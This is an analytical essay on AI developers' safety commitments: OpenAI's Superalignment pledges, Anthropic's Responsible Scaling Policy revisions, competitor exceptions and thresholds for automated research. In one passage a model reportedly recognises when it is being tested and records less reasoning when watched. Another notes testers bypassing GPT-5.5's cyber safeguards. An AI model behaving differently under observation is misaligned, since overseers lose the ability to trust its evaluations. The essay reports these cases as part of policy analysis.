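Developers have made three kinds of safety commitment. Some have promised discoveries, such as a way to align systems more intelligent than people. Some have promised actions they already knew how to take, such as setting aside chips or publishing a document. Some have committed to stop, or to add safeguards, if a model reaches a capability threshold. The uncertainty of research can excuse a developer's failure to make a promised discovery, but it is a poor excuse for failing to do something the developer already knew how to do.

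### Promised discoveries

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI acknowledged that this would take scientific breakthroughs and that the effort might not succeed.

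Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team, though it continued some alignment research elsewhere in the company. The four years it had set for solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment end in July 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI was still warning that safety progress might not keep pace with capabilities, so it evidently did not consider the problem solved.

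OpenAI would not break its word by failing to find a solution, because it had said it might fail. But OpenAI chose to close the team after ten of its forty-eight months, and it is fair to ask why. In July 2027, outsiders would struggle to tell an honest search that failed from one the company had abandoned early, unless they knew how many people and chips the company had put into the search, and for how long.

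Amodei set a similar goal in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its answers. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Anthropic had already tried something similar on a small scale. One team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault and other teams looked for it. Some of them found it with the help of interpretability tools.

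Even in 2027 it will be hard to say whether Anthropic has reached its goal of using interpretability to detect most model problems. Researchers can count how many planted faults a method finds, but nobody knows how many faults a model has, so nobody can be sure that the method detects most of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a much more modest plan to use interpretability in alignment assessments alongside adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

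Target dates like these can still be useful inside a company, because a manager can cite them when asking for staff. They do harm if people outside the company become less cautious because of them. For example, a government that put off preparing for dangerous AI because OpenAI expected to solve alignment by 2027 would have been relying on a guess.

### Promised actions

OpenAI also promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to this work. It could keep that promise by deciding who got the chips, without having to discover anything. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that Superalignment had never received anything close to this share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. When Leike left, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

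The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company keeps buying more. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing capacity does, it would grow about 116-fold in four years. The promised 20 per cent would then be less than 0.2 per cent of the total. OpenAI did not explain how it would count the share or when the team would receive it, so outsiders could not have checked whether it kept the pledge.

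Anthropic has at least shown that a developer can measure such a share. Besides the 6 per cent figure for safety work in one week of July 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports a figure of about 12 per cent for the computing power associated with research done by AI systems. Anthropic did not promise either figure in advance, but an auditor could have used the same method to check such a promise.

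At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before or during the Paris meeting. xAI published a draft as the summit opened and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. Some other signatories had nothing ready. The unpredictability of research doesn't excuse these delays, because the companies had only promised to publish a document. However, a company could also meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little.

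A developer can also fail to maintain a safeguard it already has. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed an eleven-month gap in this protection that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Preventing the gap required someone to check that the filters were working, not a research breakthrough.

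### A race between a danger and its safeguard

Conditional commitments cope better with uncertain research, as a small model shows. Suppose a dangerous capability will take two years on average to arrive and the matching safeguard will take three. Suppose also that the two waiting times are independent and exponential, like those in the earlier calculation about missing discoveries. The capability then arrives at a rate of 1/2 per year and the safeguard at a rate of 1/3. The chance that the capability comes first is its share of the combined rate:

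P(capability first) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

A developer that promised the safeguard within four years, Superalignment's deadline, would have about a 74 per cent chance (1 − e^(−4/3)) of keeping its promise. But in almost half of the cases where it met the deadline, the capability would have arrived first, and people would have been exposed to the danger until the safeguard was ready.

Now suppose the developer promises instead not to go past the capability until the safeguard exists. It can keep this promise whether the capability or the safeguard comes first. In 40 per cent of cases the safeguard is ready and the developer does not have to wait. In the other 60 per cent it waits three years on average, because under these assumptions the time researchers have already spent searching brings them no closer to success. The average wait across all cases is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 years. The wait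 has no upper limit, and the chance that it exceeds five years is 0.6 × e^(−5/3), or about 11 per cent.

| | Average time to capability | Average time to safeguard | Chance that capability comes first | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2 years | 3 years | 60% | 1.8 years |
| Capability research at half the rate | 4 years | 3 years | 43% | 1.3 years |
| Safeguard research at twice the rate | 2 years | 1.5 years | 43% | 0.6 years |
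| Both at twice the rate | 1 year | 1.5 years | 60% | 0.9 years |
| Capability research at twice the rate | 1 year | 3 years | 75% | 2.3 years |

Halving the rate of capability research improves the odds exactly as much as doubling the rate of safety research. Doubling the rate of safety research would be better because it would also shorten the waits, but nobody knows how to do that on demand. A developer can slow its own capability research whenever it likes. The last two rows show what might happen if AI systems take over more of the research. If they speed up both kinds equally, the odds stay the same, and if they mainly speed up capability research, a developer that keeps its promise will have to wait more often.

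Competition makes the promise much harder to keep. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a rival that will not wait. If the capability comes first, the chance that the safeguard arrives within those six months is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15 per cent. In the other 85 per cent of cases, the rival catches up while the developer is still waiting, so the developer loses customers and the world may face the danger anyway.

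Rodriguez (2026) argues that automated research would make companies that pause fall behind faster. A company that pauses research for a month today falls about a month behind. If its rivals' AI systems were doing all their research around the clock, she expects it could fall several months behind in the same time.

A developer also has to keep paying its bills while it waits for a safeguard. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 10 November that it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during the wait, but it would be paying for chips it had ordered for better ones.

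The model is too pessimistic in treating the two searches as independent, because a developer that cannot release its best AI model has a strong reason to move its best people to the missing safeguard. Some evidence suggests that this incentive works. In a post explaining version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own rules.

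### How Anthropic's promise changed

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the promise. The measures came in sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a higher set. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to work them out later. For the higher levels, it had therefore promised either to find safeguards it could not yet describe or not to train or deploy the models that needed them.

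The arrangement worked for ASL-3. Anthropic activated those safeguards in May 2025 and found the burden manageable. It credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But ASL-3 mostly required methods that researchers could develop quickly, so it did not test whether the company would accept a long wait.

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times.

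| Version | Some of the main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far from a threshold, instead of running tests chosen in advance. It makes a full assessment at least every six months' worth of improvements, not every three. |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one. |
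| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and ties its promises to delay to what rivals are doing. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it may consider pausing even when the policy does not require it. |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's board, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. |
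| 3.3, May 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for automated research. |

Not all of these changes weakened the policy. Letting the trust choose when to call in outsiders strengthened it, and it makes sense not to set tests years ahead, because models soon pass them all. The change to ASL-3 security is harder to judge. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant threats did not depend on insiders stealing a model, but it excluded insider theft from the standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard.

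With Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company gave up the promise to stop regardless of what other developers did. The earlier promise had not been quite absolute, since from October 2024 a footnote let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. But waiting had been the rule. Now Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated research:

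1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

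Neither promise applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is also when stopping would hurt a developer most. This situation is likely because the leading American developers are only a few months apart. Even a developer with a clear lead could usually restart before it had the safeguard. In the model above, when the capability came before the safeguard, a six-month lead would run out before the safeguard was ready in 85 per cent of cases.

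Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. It writes that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It found capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, which made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. The American government had also turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged may be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND researchers describe the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable states as "currently not possible".

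The last of these reasons is the most closely tied to unpredictable research. It is a good reason not to promise the safeguard, but a company can still promise to stop, because stopping does not require a discovery. Anthropic cites competition as its reason for dropping the promise to stop, but concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals move ahead, had not yet arisen. A defender could rightly reply that changing a promise before it comes due is more honest than breaking it afterwards, though employees, customers and lawmakers who had relied on the old promise were still left with a weaker one.

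Anthropic handled its research goals better. It now lists them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them public goals that it will openly grade, not hard commitments. It also says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to medium or below, and would continue developing one only if they brought it down to high or below. The company was already worried about recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's warning that a burst of capability gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

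In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

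OpenAI's reasoning is similar to Anthropic's. If a dangerous capability is already available to anyone, one company's restrictions do little to protect the public, and they drive customers to a careless competitor. This argument is plausible for a single, well-understood danger, but less convincing for a new model that can also do things the competitor's model cannot.

The requirement to stay more careful than the careless rival is also weaker than it looks. Suppose one company cuts its safeguards to half the usual level. A second company with this exception could cut its own to slightly above half, and a third could cite the second. Each would still be more careful than the company it was responding to, but the least careful developer would have set the level for all of them.

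Rodriguez objects that each company also sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest training run on hold after Astra proved extremely good at hacking, which is roughly what a conditional commitment should achieve. But outside testers found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

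In the spring, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well have worked, but a promise to release a model only with adequate safeguards means little if nobody outside the company can check them.

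### Knowing when a model has crossed the line

A developer can keep a conditional commitment only if somebody notices that the condition has been met. Anthropic has had trouble determining this for biological weapons. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either, because passing such tests does not show that a model could help a beginner make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and better models had come out by the time it ended. In such cases the company has applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is sensible when the safeguards exist and the burden is manageable, but a rule to stop at the first doubtful result would be far more burdensome.

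The dispute over automated research is harder still. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met if it observed or expected a "dramatic acceleration", for which all of the following must hold:

- Capabilities improve at twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.
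- They also improve at twice the fastest rate that it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In an example from Anthropic, training compute triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times (3 × 3). At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81 times (9 × 9).

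In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how its threshold, meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, applies when progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose progress would have fallen from 10 points a year to 6 because ideas were running out, but AI systems raised it to 12. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without them, but only 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about the August risk report, in which he found the rules "serious but not literal".

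Outsiders had questioned Anthropic's judgement on this subject before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

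Cotra read METR's larger study, published in early November, as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had given a figure of at least 1.5 only six weeks earlier.

METR's main public measurement was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval is treated as a probability range for the true figure, with uncertainty roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is a little more than one in three. With measurements this imprecise, the measured figure would have to be about 2.6 for an observer to be 95 per cent sure that the pace had doubled. A developer that waited for that much evidence might act many months late.

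The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest stretch before AI was contributing much. If that stretch was 20 per cent faster than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.7-fold increase by Anthropic's. The figures needed to work out which is right are not public.

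On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain about this. On 10 November, in an amendment to its prospectus, it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter post that also credits a bot as an author, quotes this statement.

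These statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an acceleration it expects. This is sensible, since by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. But it makes a conditional commitment depend on a forecast, which is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no announcement outside the prospectus, and someone looking for the company's safety decisions might not think to look there. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis within weeks.

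Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes these as steps the company meant to have taken by the time it reached the threshold. The promises to delay would apply only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its competitors were careful, and public test scores in the autumn showed no clear lead. Under the 2023 policy, a developer that reached a threshold without the required safeguards would have had to stop. Anthropic's decision three weeks later to postpone its next training run was voluntary.

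### Does it help to name a milestone?

Some computer scientists doubt that any threshold in AI progress should be given so much importance. They argue mainly that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not a milestone anyone could act on. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked from the first explosion and changed the war within weeks. AGI has many competing definitions, and a system might satisfy several and still fail at ordinary jobs. Businesses would need years or decades to reorganise around it. Its benefits and harms would also depend on what people connected it to and allowed it to control. People could therefore decide only in retrospect which system had been AGI, and a government could not work out what to do from a company's announcement that it had built one.

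There is a strong objection to any promise that takes effect when someone builds AGI. A developer could trigger or avoid the promise through how it defines AGI, and it may have commercial reasons to do either.

This argument is weaker against narrower thresholds. A threshold can be useful even if the danger does not jump at that point. A speed limit works because drivers and police can both read a car's speed and know what follows from exceeding the limit. A threshold for help with cyberattacks can work in the same way if testers can measure the ability well enough. The slow spread of AI through the economy also matters less for automated research, because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory on the day it finishes training.

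But the sceptics are right that a model's danger depends on more than its ability. The same model is riskier with access to its developer's training systems than without it. A developer could therefore also define thresholds by what it allows a model to do. For example, it might promise to have specified monitoring in place before it lets any model change the code that trains its successor. The developer would know when it had reached that threshold, because it would be making the decision itself.

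### What a developer can fairly be held to

A developer that promises a discovery by a certain date should have to show that it tried, by reporting what it spent, what it found and when it gave up. It should not call a problem solved just because the deadline has come. Nobody can fairly blame it for failing to make the discovery, unless it used the date to persuade others to accept a risk. For example, a company that told lawmakers they needed no safety rules because it would solve alignment by 2027 would have taken on the risk of delay, like a builder who agrees to a fixed completion date.

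Developers should not get the same leeway for promised actions as for promised research results, because they control whether they act. OpenAI could have given the Superalignment team the chips it was promised, and the companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit could all have published a framework within nine months. If circumstances change, a developer can ask to be released from such a promise, but it should do so openly and before the promise comes due.

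A developer that makes a conditional commitment may be unable to build the required safeguard, but it can still stop. If it has promised to stop, people can hold it to that however its research is going. Competition may justify an exception if the company stated it when it made the promise, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies both state one. Outsiders should treat the exception as part of the promise and not count on either company to wait while a careless rival catches up.

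Safety commitments that depend on research also need some protection against being rewritten. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, but the company may publish a change on the day it takes effect. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research four months before concluding that it had met the threshold. The new definition may well be better, and there is no evidence that Anthropic changed it to avoid an obligation. A developer could remove that suspicion by giving several months' notice of any change that loosens a commitment, and by letting an outside reviewer apply the old definition until the change takes effect.
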